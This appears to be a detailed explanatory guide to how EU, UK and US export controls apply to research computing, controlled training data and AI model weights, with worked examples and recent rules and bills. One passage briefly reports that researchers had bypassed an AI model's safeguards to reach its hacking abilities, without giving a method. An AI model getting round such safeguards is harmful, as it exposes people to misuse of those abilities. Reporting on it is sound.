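Most technical assistance needs no licence. Under Article 8, a provider needs one if the national authority has told it that the listed items involved may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for missiles that could carry them, or for certain military uses, such as those in countries under an arms embargo. A provider that learns of such a purpose on its own must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The article also covers help given inside the EU to a temporary visitor who lives outside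 it. It exempts help for residents of close partner countries, public-domain information and basic scientific research.

A CSC specialist who helps an engineer in India speed up a fluid-dynamics program is providing ordinary support. If the ministry then informs CSC in writing that the engineer's institute is designing a missile with listed equipment, the specialist needs a licence before helping the engineer again.

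The words "any other technical service" leave room to argue that computing time itself is technical assistance, since giving a missile designer an account could count as a service in support of the missile. That would bring computing time under control in a narrow set of cases, but as assistance, not as a dual-use item, as CSC claims. Under either reading, an operator should not keep an account open once it knows of such a purpose.

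The UK's Export Control Order 2008 bans technical assistance to people or places outside the UK if the provider knows, or the government has told them, that the help is for weapons of mass destruction. It also covers technology transfers within the UK if the sender knows that the technology is for such weapons abroad. Under the equivalent US rule, US persons anywhere in the world need a licence to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military-intelligence bodies. The May 2025 guidance applied this rule to training AI models.

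### A student logs in from Tbilisi

A doctoral student employed by a Finnish university studies airflow in jet engines and runs her simulations at CSC. The EU control list includes software for detailed engine modelling that has been checked against wind-tunnel measurements, as her group's program has. The group has never published the source code. She spends two weeks with her parents in Georgia. The EU's general authorisation for close partners does not include Georgia, and the narrower authorisations do not cover this software there either.

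On Monday she logs in to see whether her job has finished. The screen shows a job number, a running time and an error message. None of this is controlled software or technology, so she has not exported anything. She can also restart the job, because the program runs in Finland and she sends only a command. US law does not prohibit the session, since the chips have not moved and her employer is Finnish. CSC's terms allow it because Georgia is not a sanctioned country. If her account were with NAISS, the same check would break the operator's location rule, even though it exports nothing.

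On Tuesday she downloads the source code to fix the error on her laptop. This is an export of listed software to Georgia, and she or her university needed a licence from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs beforehand, even though she helped write the code, nobody else will see it and she will delete it before flying home. If an American partner contributed the code, the download may also be a re-export under the EAR, in which case the university needs a US licence or an applicable exception.

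Leaving the file on the cluster and reading it in a remote text editor would still be an export, because the text of the code would travel to her screen in Tbilisi. Taking a copy on her laptop would have been an export as well. A colleague in Helsinki could fix the error for her, as long as they did not discuss the controlled parts of the method by phone. If her parents lived in Oslo, the general authorisation would cover the download, subject to its conditions.

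### Bills to control remote access directly

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

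Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale. It is also not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

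The Cloud Security Act deals with cloud services based in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in the House on 26 June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), existing law stops cloud companies from passing customers' content or records to the government, and the bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Moolenaar said it would "require" companies to verify who their users are. The provisions IANS describes permit reporting but do not require identity checks, so the bill may do less than he suggested.

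Supporters of tighter control argue that banning chip sales achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Michael Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, made this point to Congress. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule for the same reason in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS believes that large amounts of rented computing power can be used to train models that help develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage.

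The shift of chip imports to Southeast Asia supports the argument that companies were using the gap. The best-known case, the Singapore company Megaspeed, is more ambiguous. It rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, but US investigators suspect it of sending chips to China, which was already illegal. Stricter rules on renting would not have addressed that. For the controlling government, renting has an advantage over exporting chips, because a provider can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous.

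Providers object mainly to the compliance work and the uncertainty. Wise expects the Remote Access Security Act to disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export. Legal authority is also in question. BIS had pressed for the Act, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS then issued a rule without one. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

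Operators will probably refuse researchers access in more cases than the law requires. A centre gains little by letting a student check a job from Tbilisi, but it risks its relationship with its American suppliers if it misjudges a case. NAISS's rules are already much stricter than the law. If remote access itself needed a licence for some users, a centre with two or three compliance staff might block logins from whole countries, even for its own employees on holiday there.

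Operators in Europe can submit comments on the November rule to BIS until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres as the points to raise.

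## Controlled code, controlled data and prohibited end uses

The student in Tbilisi needed a licence because her program was on a control list. Most files that users upload to a public machine are not on any list, but the operator rarely knows what the files contain, so users have to work out which ones are controlled. An unlisted file can still need a licence if someone plans to use it for a weapon or, in some countries, for military work.

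### What users bring

The student's engine-modelling program falls under entry 9D004.a of the EU control list. Entry 0D001 covers software specially designed for listed nuclear goods, such as reactors and enrichment plants. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, also mentions source code for some acoustic processing, design software for semiconductors, and encryption. Using a general fluid-dynamics package on a jet engine does not make the package a listed item.

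Training data, such as dimensioned drawings or process settings, can be controlled as technology, but much technical material is too general to be controlled. The Commission excludes brochures, safety data sheets, block diagrams without detailed data and photographs without measurements. Often only a few pages of a report are controlled, and the rest can be shared freely.

Research groups often get such data from a company, and the Commission advises them to ask the company for the data's control status. The commercial documents may already show it, because a firm that transfers a listed item within the EU must state in them that the item is subject to control if exported.

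### From control list to technical parameter

Every entry on the EU list has a code, such as 9A012.a for certain drones. The 9 is the category (aerospace and propulsion), and the A stands for complete systems and components. The other letters are B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The number 012 shows that the entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The UK list uses the same codes.

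Suppose a university group in Espoo wants to train a model on CSC's Roihu that proposes heat treatments for strong steels. A steelmaker gives the group 4,000 unpublished production records. Some concern maraging steel, which is strong enough for aircraft landing gear and also for the rotors of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The group would classify the records as follows:

1. It looks up the goods. Steel is a material, so the entry is in category 1 under C. Entry 1C216 covers maraging steel capable of a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C. A neighbouring entry, 1C116, has lower limits for certain sheets and tubes usable in missiles.
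2. It looks up the information. The group has records and no steel, so it turns to the letter E. Entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing the materials listed under 1C.
3. It compares each record with the limit. A record that gives the ageing temperature and time for a 2,000-megapascal grade is controlled. A record that gives only the strength is not, because nobody could make the steel from it. A recipe for a 1,700-megapascal grade is outside 1C216, but the group still has to check it against 1C116.
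4. It looks for exclusions. The two that matter most are for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. Unpublished factory records fit neither.
5. It checks the national list. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, seven EU countries, including Finland, Sweden and Germany, have added entries of their own for emerging technologies.

If 60 of the 4,000 records are controlled, the group can still train on all of them in Finland without a licence, because nothing leaves the EU. It should keep the 60 in a separate folder that only named colleagues in the EU can open. It should also check whether the trained model is controlled, since an answer that gives a working recipe for a 2,000-megapascal grade contains the same information as the record.

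Step 3 depends on the word "required". In most categories the list controls only the information responsible for reaching the listed performance, and some entries set two limits. The Commission's example is an analogue-to-digital converter chip, which was listed in 2020 if it had a resolution of 16 bits or more and took over 65 million samples per second. A document that explains how to reach only the speed or only the resolution is not controlled under that entry. Required information stays controlled even if a company uses it to make an ordinary product.

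Classifications go out of date because the EU revises its control list about once a year. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates the previous version to 14 November 2025, and AEB's *Check your material master* dates the latest to 19 November 2026.

Researchers can also ask the authorities whether an item is controlled. The UK government offers an online goods checker and a classification service, both described in *UK strategic export controls*. In the United States, BIS classifies items on request, but the exporter first has to confirm that the item is not on the State Department's separate list of defence items.

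### Who can open a file on a shared machine

A project folder on a supercomputer is normally open to every member of the project, wherever they are. Under the UK government's March 2021 guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, the exporter needs any required export licence before saving a file that members abroad can open immediately. If each member needs individual permission to open the file, the exporter should get the licence before granting that permission.

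The American deemed-export rule is narrower on this point. BIS does not treat access alone as a release, so a foreign colleague in the United States who could open a controlled file but never does has not received an export.

Administrators can usually open everything on the machine. Under *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a cloud provider's technical staff abroad are not intended recipients, so the owner of the data needs no licence for them if it has protected the files through encryption, access management or similar safeguards. It does need a licence if staff abroad will open the files on purpose, or if a foreign security firm is likely to read controlled files while testing the system for weaknesses. When a help desk abroad takes over a user's screen, the user should close anything controlled first. The owner of the technology remains responsible even if the provider manages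 the accounts.

Backups create copies that a project leader may forget. The University of Bristol does not back up user data on Isambard-AI and expects users to keep their own copies, which may end up with a commercial cloud company that mirrors them in another country. UK controls depend on who will open the file, not where the server is. A British group can keep naval designs on a server in Iceland without a licence if only people in the UK have access. A Canadian partner who uploads a controlled file to Bristol and later retrieves it also needs no UK licence. Under the EU definition, the destination itself counts, so a Finnish group that mirrors listed data in India has a weaker case for doing so without a licence.

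Under the British guidance, someone abroad may also use a listed program without a licence if it stays on the machine in Britain, because no software reaches them. The guidance gives the example of design software for flight-control systems. The results can still need a licence if they contain controlled technology. EU law leaves open whether this kind of remote use needs a licence.

### Does encryption avoid the need for a licence?

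In the United States it can. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets the four conditions that BIS has set:

- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted from the sender, or the sender's own network within one country, to the recipient or the recipient's network, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
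- Nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country, such as China or Russia. Data that merely passes through on the internet does not count as stored.

An American group may keep an encrypted copy of a controlled file in Frankfurt or Mumbai without a licence, and a foreign administrator who can copy the encrypted file does not receive its contents. But sharing the key requires the same authorisation as sharing the file if the sender knows that the key will let someone read the file without the necessary licence.

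The rule helps much less with computing, because it covers sending and storing data, and GPUs ordinarily train on decrypted data. An American researcher who decrypts a controlled file on Isambard-AI has moved readable technology to the UK, and the normal export rules apply. Many storage systems also encrypt their disks with keys that the operator holds, which does not meet the second condition.

The EU has no equivalent of the American rule. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) calls for general licences or harmonised interpretations for transmissions to a cloud, and the Commission's guidance for research organisations mentions end-to-end encryption only as a possible safeguard. In October 2025 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE used its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) to ask for a rule like the American one, complaining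 that the definition of export is ambiguous and leads to differing requirements within the EU. According to Global Sanctions' *Export controls*, countries generally do not treat storage on a foreign server as an export if encryption and identity checks prevent anyone abroad from gaining access. This practice does not bind national authorities, so a European group should ask its own authority before relying on it.

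Britain requires a licence for a controlled transfer even if the file is encrypted, so a British researcher who emails an encrypted controlled drawing to a colleague in Singapore needs one. For backups, the outcome is often the same as in the United States, because storing a copy abroad that only people in the UK can open is not a transfer.

### End-use controls

End-use controls apply to items that are not on any control list, including most AI models and training data. They differ in which purposes they cover and in how much the exporter has to know for a control to apply.

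| | Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) | Military use | Military intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Knowledge, suspicion or official notice | In 17 embargoed destinations: knowledge or notice for use in military equipment or its production; notice only for other work for the armed forces | Notice only |
| EU | Knowledge or notice; in some member states also suspicion | The same, for countries under an arms embargo | No separate control |
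| US | Knowledge or notice | In China and some other countries: knowledge or notice, mostly for items on a special list | Knowledge or notice, for any item subject to the EAR |

In Britain and the EU, an exporter who knows of a prohibited end use must generally tell the authority, which decides whether a licence is needed. In the United States, an exporter with that knowledge automatically needs a licence.

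The WMD control is the broadest. The British definition, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls*, includes detecting and identifying chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as developing them. A model that recognises chemical shells in photographs for a clearance team abroad would fall within it, even though its purpose is protective. The group would probably get a licence more easily than a weapons project would, but it would still have to apply for one.

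EU countries differ on whether suspicion alone obliges exporters, including universities, to apply for a licence. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists 15 states, plus Flanders and Wallonia in Belgium, that require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting a WMD or covered military use. Finland, Sweden and Italy are among them, while Germany, France and the Netherlands are not. Compute operators can add their own reporting duties. NAISS's *Export Control and Sanctions* (2026) contractually requires users, project leaders and administrators to report suspected violations to the centre, which may pass them to the Swedish export authority or the police.

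**A vision model for a partner with military ties.** A British university group has trained a general vision model on publicly funded GPU hours. The model recognises vehicles in photographs. It is not on any control list and has not been published. A professor at a Chinese university asks for the weights for research on driverless cars. Her department's website shows that she also works on unmanned vehicles for the army.

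*Military end-use controls*, UK government guidance updated in May 2026, has a very similar example about civil vehicle technology. China is one of the 17 embargoed destinations. The professor's army project does not by itself prove that the army will use this model. If she writes that her team will install it in a military vehicle, the group is aware of a military end use and must contact the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the government's licensing office. Without such a statement, the control applies only if ECJU has told the group in writing that it needs a licence.

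ECJU runs an advisory service on foreign recipients. The guidance tells exporters to use it when they know that an item may go to an embargoed country's armed forces or to an organisation working for them, so the group should not just wait for a letter. The service's advice is not a formal notice, but it can affect what the group is aware of later. Once ECJU has given notice, sending the weights without a licence is a crime. If the group applies for a licence, receives a notice and withdraws the application, it still needs a licence to send the model to that professor.

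ECJU aims to decide 70% of individual licence applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60, but warns that applications for embargoed destinations take longer. A Gateway allocation lasts three months, so a project that has to pause for a licence decision could lose much of its computing time.

In the EU, it is doubtful whether the military end-use control applies to China. Regulation 2021/821 counts only arms embargoes that the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has formally imposed, and the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989. A Finnish group that received the same request would have to ask its ministry. If the professor instead wanted the model adapted to track people covertly through intercepted video, a separate control on cyber-surveillance could apply. It covers non-listed items meant for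 internal repression or serious human rights violations. Sweden, unlike Finland, extends it to exporters who only suspect such a use.

An American group would have to pass two tests, because BIS applies every control that fits. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* restricts exports for China's military only if the items are on a special list, so the group would need to classify the model first. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR. A model that is not on the first rule's list would still need a licence if the group knew that a Chinese military-intelligence unit would use it to sort surveillance images. The May 2025 guidance on AI training relies partly on the second rule.

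The Commission lists warning signs that help to identify risky partners. They include a partner who states a civilian purpose but has ties to the military of an embargoed country, a request for performance well beyond the stated need, and a funder who refuses a clause against military use. None of these creates a licence requirement by itself, but they make it harder to claim later that nobody could have known.

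Britain added another control in 2026 to stop people evading trade sanctions. According to the University of Cambridge, it covers sanctioned items and technology that are not on any UK control list and are going to a country that is not under sanctions, if the government has told the exporter that they may be diverted to a country that is. For example, the government could notify a group that shares unlisted software with a partner in Kazakhstan because of a risk that the partner will pass it to Russia.

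### Defence data, classified data and secure enclaves

The United States controls defence data more strictly than dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and related technical data, such as design details of a guided missile. Giving this data to a foreign person requires the department's authorisation or an exemption, whether that person is abroad or in the United States. An exemption introduced in 2024 allows approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia to transfer many items among themselves without a licence.

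The ITAR have an encryption rule like the one in the EAR. Under the text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the data must be unclassified and encrypted end to end. According to a comparison of the two rules on JD Supra, other encryption methods must be at least as strong as AES-128. Nobody may intentionally send the data to a person in Russia or an ITAR-proscribed country, or store it there. The limit described above applies here too, because a training job needs readable data. A shared European machine with an international staff is therefore a poor place for ITAR data, and an ordinary American university cluster may be no better if some of its administrators are foreign nationals.

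The British government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and the University of Bristol forbids work above OFFICIAL on Isambard-AI. Users may process material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which covers the more sensitive information within the OFFICIAL level, but only if they apply adequate protections themselves, because the facility does not do so automatically. Classification is separate from export control, so a company's centrifuge drawings may need an export licence even if they carry no government marking.

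Bristol's terms contain no general ban on listed data and leave compliance with British and American export law to the user institution. CLIMB, a British computing service for research on microbes, is stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires prior approval from CLIMB's management for any activity involving export-controlled technologies or data. The rule is relevant to microbial research because the EU list includes dangerous viruses and the technology for producing them. The Commission's examples of research that could trigger controls include altering the virus that causes lumpy skin disease in cattle so that it can infect people. CLIMB's administrators may also look at user data for operational or security purposes, so a group with controlled files would need to know where those administrators work.

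Some centres put sensitive work in a secure enclave, a separate part of the system with tighter limits on who can enter, what software runs and how data leaves. The University of Cambridge's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its secure research platform tells users to treat all data as confidential unless it is labelled otherwise. They may work only in their allocated area, and may not install software without authorisation or send sensitive data by email. In the United States, Purdue University built a cluster called Weber for research covered by the EAR or the ITAR. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy set up a secure strand of the NAIRR pilot for sensitive data.

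The purpose of an enclave matters when a group chooses one. The Cambridge policy covers personal and confidential data and does not mention export control. Its restrictions would help a group keep listed drawings away from other users, but if a collaborator in India opened the drawings through an account in the same area, that would still be an export.

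## Sharing, transferring and publishing trained models

After training, a project may want to send its model weights to a partner, store them abroad or publish them online. As of December 2026, the US control list has no entry for model weights, and the British and EU lists do not appear to have one either. Projects can therefore send most models trained on public AI compute to most countries without an export licence. They may still need a licence if a model contains controlled information or if they know of a prohibited use. Compute operators' contracts also forbid some transfers that the law allows.

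### Are weights software or technology?

American, EU and British export control rules define "software" and "technology" in almost the same way. Software is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology is information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Model weights fit neither definition neatly. A weights file consists of numbers, and the instructions for multiplying them are in separate code. The numbers in a general-purpose model are also not information about how to make any particular product.

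When BIS listed weights in January 2025, it classed them as technology, although the same rule described AI models as software programs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, concludes that giving someone access to the weights is "probably a technology release", because the weights and the architecture together are the entire working model. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that word dates from 1996 or earlier, well before AI models of this kind.

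Technology that is subject to the EAR but is not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most destinations without a licence. They need one for embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, for blacklisted recipients and for prohibited end uses. An American university's unpublished birdsong classifier would normally be EAR99.

The EU and British authorities do not seem to have published a position on model weights, so a group has to look at what its release contains. A neural network that replaces the jet-engine program from the Tbilisi example, packaged with the code that runs it, is software and could fall under the same entry, 9D004.a. A model that outputs recipes for centrifuge steel could count as technology. The birdsong classifier matches no entry as either software or technology. For listed items, the category matters because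 one of the European research exemptions covers technology but not software.

### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled model weights directly only once, through entry 4E091 of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

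Hardly any user of public AI compute could have reached that threshold. At its dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, a GH200 does about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 28 million GPU hours

All of Isambard-AI would need 215 days to reach the threshold at its theoretical top speed, which real training runs do not achieve. The largest Innovator allocation, 150,000 GPU hours, gives about 5 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

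BIS left out three groups of models that might otherwise have met the threshold:

- Models whose weights were already published.
- Published models that someone had trained further, if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 5 × 10²⁵.
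- Unpublished models less capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free.

For everything else, exporters needed a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world. An exception covered recipients in the 18 allied countries of the rule's top tier. BIS planned to refuse applications for most other destinations, because weights stolen once can be copied and spread everywhere. BIS added no restrictions on using a model through an interface.

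The entry also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. If a British company had trained a large enough model at Bristol and wanted to send it to a hospital group in Brazil, it would have needed the US government's permission, even if no American had worked on the model.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so in practice nobody had to comply. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although some writers, including the Harvard essayist, took the announcement to mean that BIS had rescinded it. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Holland & Knight reports that the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 removed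 both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights.

Weights trained in Bristol or Espoo no longer come under the EAR just because they were trained on chips that do. They can still come under it for other reasons, for instance if the group fine-tuned an unpublished model it received from an American company. Some BIS chip licences for China also still include conditions on weights.

The EU, the UK and the Wassenaar Arrangement do not appear to have adopted a counterpart to 4E091. Wassenaar members decide by consensus and Russia is a member, so Western governments have increasingly put new technology controls on their national lists instead. A group with a potentially sensitive model should still check the current EU list and its own country's additions before release.

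### Controlling a single model by letter

BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item by writing to the exporter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used this power to require a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

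Mayer Brown relates the letter to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed their hacking abilities. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on the control on military-intelligence use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essayist are more doubtful, because the military-intelligence control concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person. The department also did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to make, although the definition of technology seems to require one.

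On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. It later withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a licence "is no longer required". In the meantime, a legal technology company with staff in Canada had sued over the letter.

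The department could apply the same reasoning to other developers if it used these powers again. For public AI compute, the more immediate risk is to projects that depend on a commercial model. NAIRR has offered researchers hosted models from private companies, and a project built on Fable 5 would have lost access in June regardless of its members' nationalities. A letter of this kind binds the company that receives it, so a university group working with its own weights would not have been affected.

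### The exemptions for publication and research

Technology on a control list is exempt if it is public or comes from certain kinds of research. The exemptions have similar names in the US and Europe but different conditions.

| Exemption | Condition | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Published" (US) | The public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website | Technology and software, with exceptions such as some encryption software |
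| "Fundamental research" (US) | Scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely; the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons; they intend to publish the result | Technology and software |
| "In the public domain" (EU, UK) | It is already available without restrictions on passing it on; copyright does not count as a restriction | Technology and software |
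| "Basic scientific research" (EU, UK) | The work mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim | Technology only |

**Gated release.** Many developers require people to request access before downloading weights. If the developer approves everyone who accepts the licence and lets them pass the weights on, the release probably still counts as published. It probably does not if the developer chooses among applicants or forbids them to share the weights. A ban on using the model for weapons should not affect whether the release counts as published, because it restricts use rather than sharing, but regulators have given little guidance on AI licences. A developer who limits access for safety reasons may therefore lose an exemption that would apply if the weights were available to everyone. The exemption matters only if the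 model contains listed technology.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software because so many people already used its models. That seems hard to reconcile with the definition of published software, since the public received the models' answers, not the models.

In the United States, work can still qualify for the fundamental research exemption if the sponsor reviews results before publication to protect patent rights, provided this causes only a temporary delay, or to remove confidential information that it supplied. The work does not qualify if the sponsor can block publication for other commercial reasons, but the exemption becomes available again once the sponsor gives up that right. If the steelmaker in the Espoo example had funded an American group and kept the right to stop publication, the group might have needed a licence to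 show a foreign colleague in its own laboratory a controlled recipe that it had discovered.

The European definition concerns the purpose of the research and does not mention publication, so a veto on publication does not by itself remove the exemption. But a steelmaker that pays for research into better heat treatments usually has a practical aim, which could remove it.

**Inputs and unreleased results.** The fundamental research exemption covers the results of research but generally not its inputs, so the steelmaker's records would stay controlled even if the American group published every result. The exemption also applies only to items the group intends to publish. If the group plans to publish a paper but keep the weights private, the exemption covers only the findings in the paper.

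Much of companies' work on public AI compute, such as product development under Rapid Access, is too applied to qualify for the exemption for basic scientific research. Universities can lose the exemption too, because the test applies to the project, not the institution. The European Commission's guidance for research organisations uses a scale of technological maturity to help with borderline cases.

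**First publication.** The EU and UK exemption covers information that has already been made available, so on its wording it does not permit a group to publish controlled technology for the first time. The best-known dispute concerned the virologist Ron Fouchier, who had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case is weak authority.

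American dual-use rules are more lenient here. Publishing technology generally takes it outside the EAR, and researchers do not need BIS's approval first. The ITAR, which cover defence data, do require approval before publication.

### Six ordinary ways of sharing a model

Most academic models match no control list. Such a model needs no licence for any of the acts below, provided that the sender knows of no prohibited use and nobody involved is under sanctions or an embargo. The table covers weights that contain listed technology.

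| Act | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Posting open weights | Usually no licence, because publication takes them outside the EAR | Licence needed before posting |
| Sending an unpublished checkpoint to a co-author abroad | Licence, unless the group will publish the weights and meets the other conditions for an exemption | Licence, unless the work is basic scientific research and the weights count as technology |
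| Copying weights to cloud storage abroad | No licence if they stay encrypted under BIS's four conditions | UK: no licence if only people in the UK can open them. EU: ask the national authority |
| Offering the model only through an interface | No licence for access, on BIS's long-standing view; possibly one for the answers | Probably no licence for access; one for answers that contain listed technology |
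| Carrying the weights abroad on a laptop | Licence, unless the files stay encrypted or a licence exception applies | Licence, unless an exemption or a general licence applies |
| Fine-tuning on controlled data, then releasing the weights | Depends on whether the group may publish what the weights reveal | Licence before release if the weights reveal the controlled data |

**Checkpoints.** Collaborators often exchange dozens of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The US definition of "published" also covers material sent to co-authors, at home or abroad, if the group intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The material can be a dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", which may include weights. A group that relies on this should put its plan to release the weights in writing before sharing them, because checkpoints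 it never meant to publish do not qualify.

**Interfaces.** Someone who uses a model through an interface sends questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on the provider's machine. On BIS's older view of cloud services, nothing has left the country. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic contradicted that view. The Harvard essayist expects the department to justify the letter by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on many of another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities.

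Giving a foreign national access to a model arguably does not release the technology behind it, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat potential access to technology as a release. Foreign nationals in the United States can also receive compiled programs without a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Access to a model looks similar. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, but BIS would have a stronger case if it openly changed the definition of "release" instead of stretching it in a letter.

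A model's answers may also be exports. If an engineer in India gets the ageing temperature and time for a 2,000-megapascal grade from the steel model, the operator of the interface has probably exported that recipe. The Harvard essayist reports that Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual answers count as technology in this way. A group with such a model could limit the interface to users in its own country or block questions about grades above the threshold, though neither measure is perfect.

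Taking a laptop with controlled weights abroad falls under the same rule as the student's source code in Tbilisi. People easily forget this because carrying a computer does not feel like sending anything. As in that case, travellers can avoid the problem by leaving the weights at home and starting jobs remotely.

**Fine-tuning on controlled data.** Suppose the Espoo group trains a model on all 4,000 of its records, including the 60 controlled ones, and wants to post the weights. Authorities have not published a test for whether weights contain controlled technology, and inspecting the weights directly does not help. The group could prompt the model instead. If the model reproduces the heat treatment for any of the 60 records, or generates a usable one for another grade above the limit, the group should treat the weights as technology under entry 1E001 and ask the Finnish ministry before posting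 them.

Starting from a published model does not help either, because the public-domain exemption covers the original weights but not the group's additions. The simplest solution is to train the public version on the other 3,940 records and keep the full version inside the EU. The group should still test the public version, since a model trained on neighbouring grades can sometimes predict a withheld recipe. An operator may require users of free compute to publish their results, as Bristol does, but this does not override the need for a licence.

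### What the Swedish centre's policy adds

NAISS's May 2026 policy is unusually specific about AI. It states that US export restrictions "may also apply" to models, training data, model weights, inference services (running a trained model for users) and fine-tuning workflows. When NAISS adopted the policy, 4E091 was still in the regulations, though BIS did not enforce it. Since November 2026, the statement has been true only in narrower cases, such as a model that contains listed technology or one for a military-intelligence agency. It has little support in BIS's published opinions for inference services, although the letter to Anthropic came 16 days after the policy.

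The word "may" makes the list a reasonable warning. The policy's ban on transfers, however, is binding and goes further than the law. It covers any country or organisation "subject to export restrictions or sanctions", and NAISS names China among the countries that US rules restrict. Read literally, the ban prohibits a Swedish ecologist from sending the birdsong classifier to a colleague in Beijing, which Swedish and American law would normally allow.

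The policy also has no exception for published work or basic research. Anyone in Iran or Russia may be able to download a model from a public repository, so a strict reading could rule out open release altogether. NAISS probably did not intend this for a national research service. A user who plans to post weights could ask NAISS support to confirm in writing that open release is allowed, because the centre can suspend accounts without notice.

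### Should open release stay exempt?

BIS left published weights out of 4E091 because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Open weights let small groups study model safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small firms use them for products that the large developers do not make, such as specialised translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can examine them without asking the developer's permission.

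The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may also limit controls on publishing model weights. In 2000 a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that it covers the source code of encryption programs. Weights are a harder case because people don't read them to learn how something works, as programmers do with source code. Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

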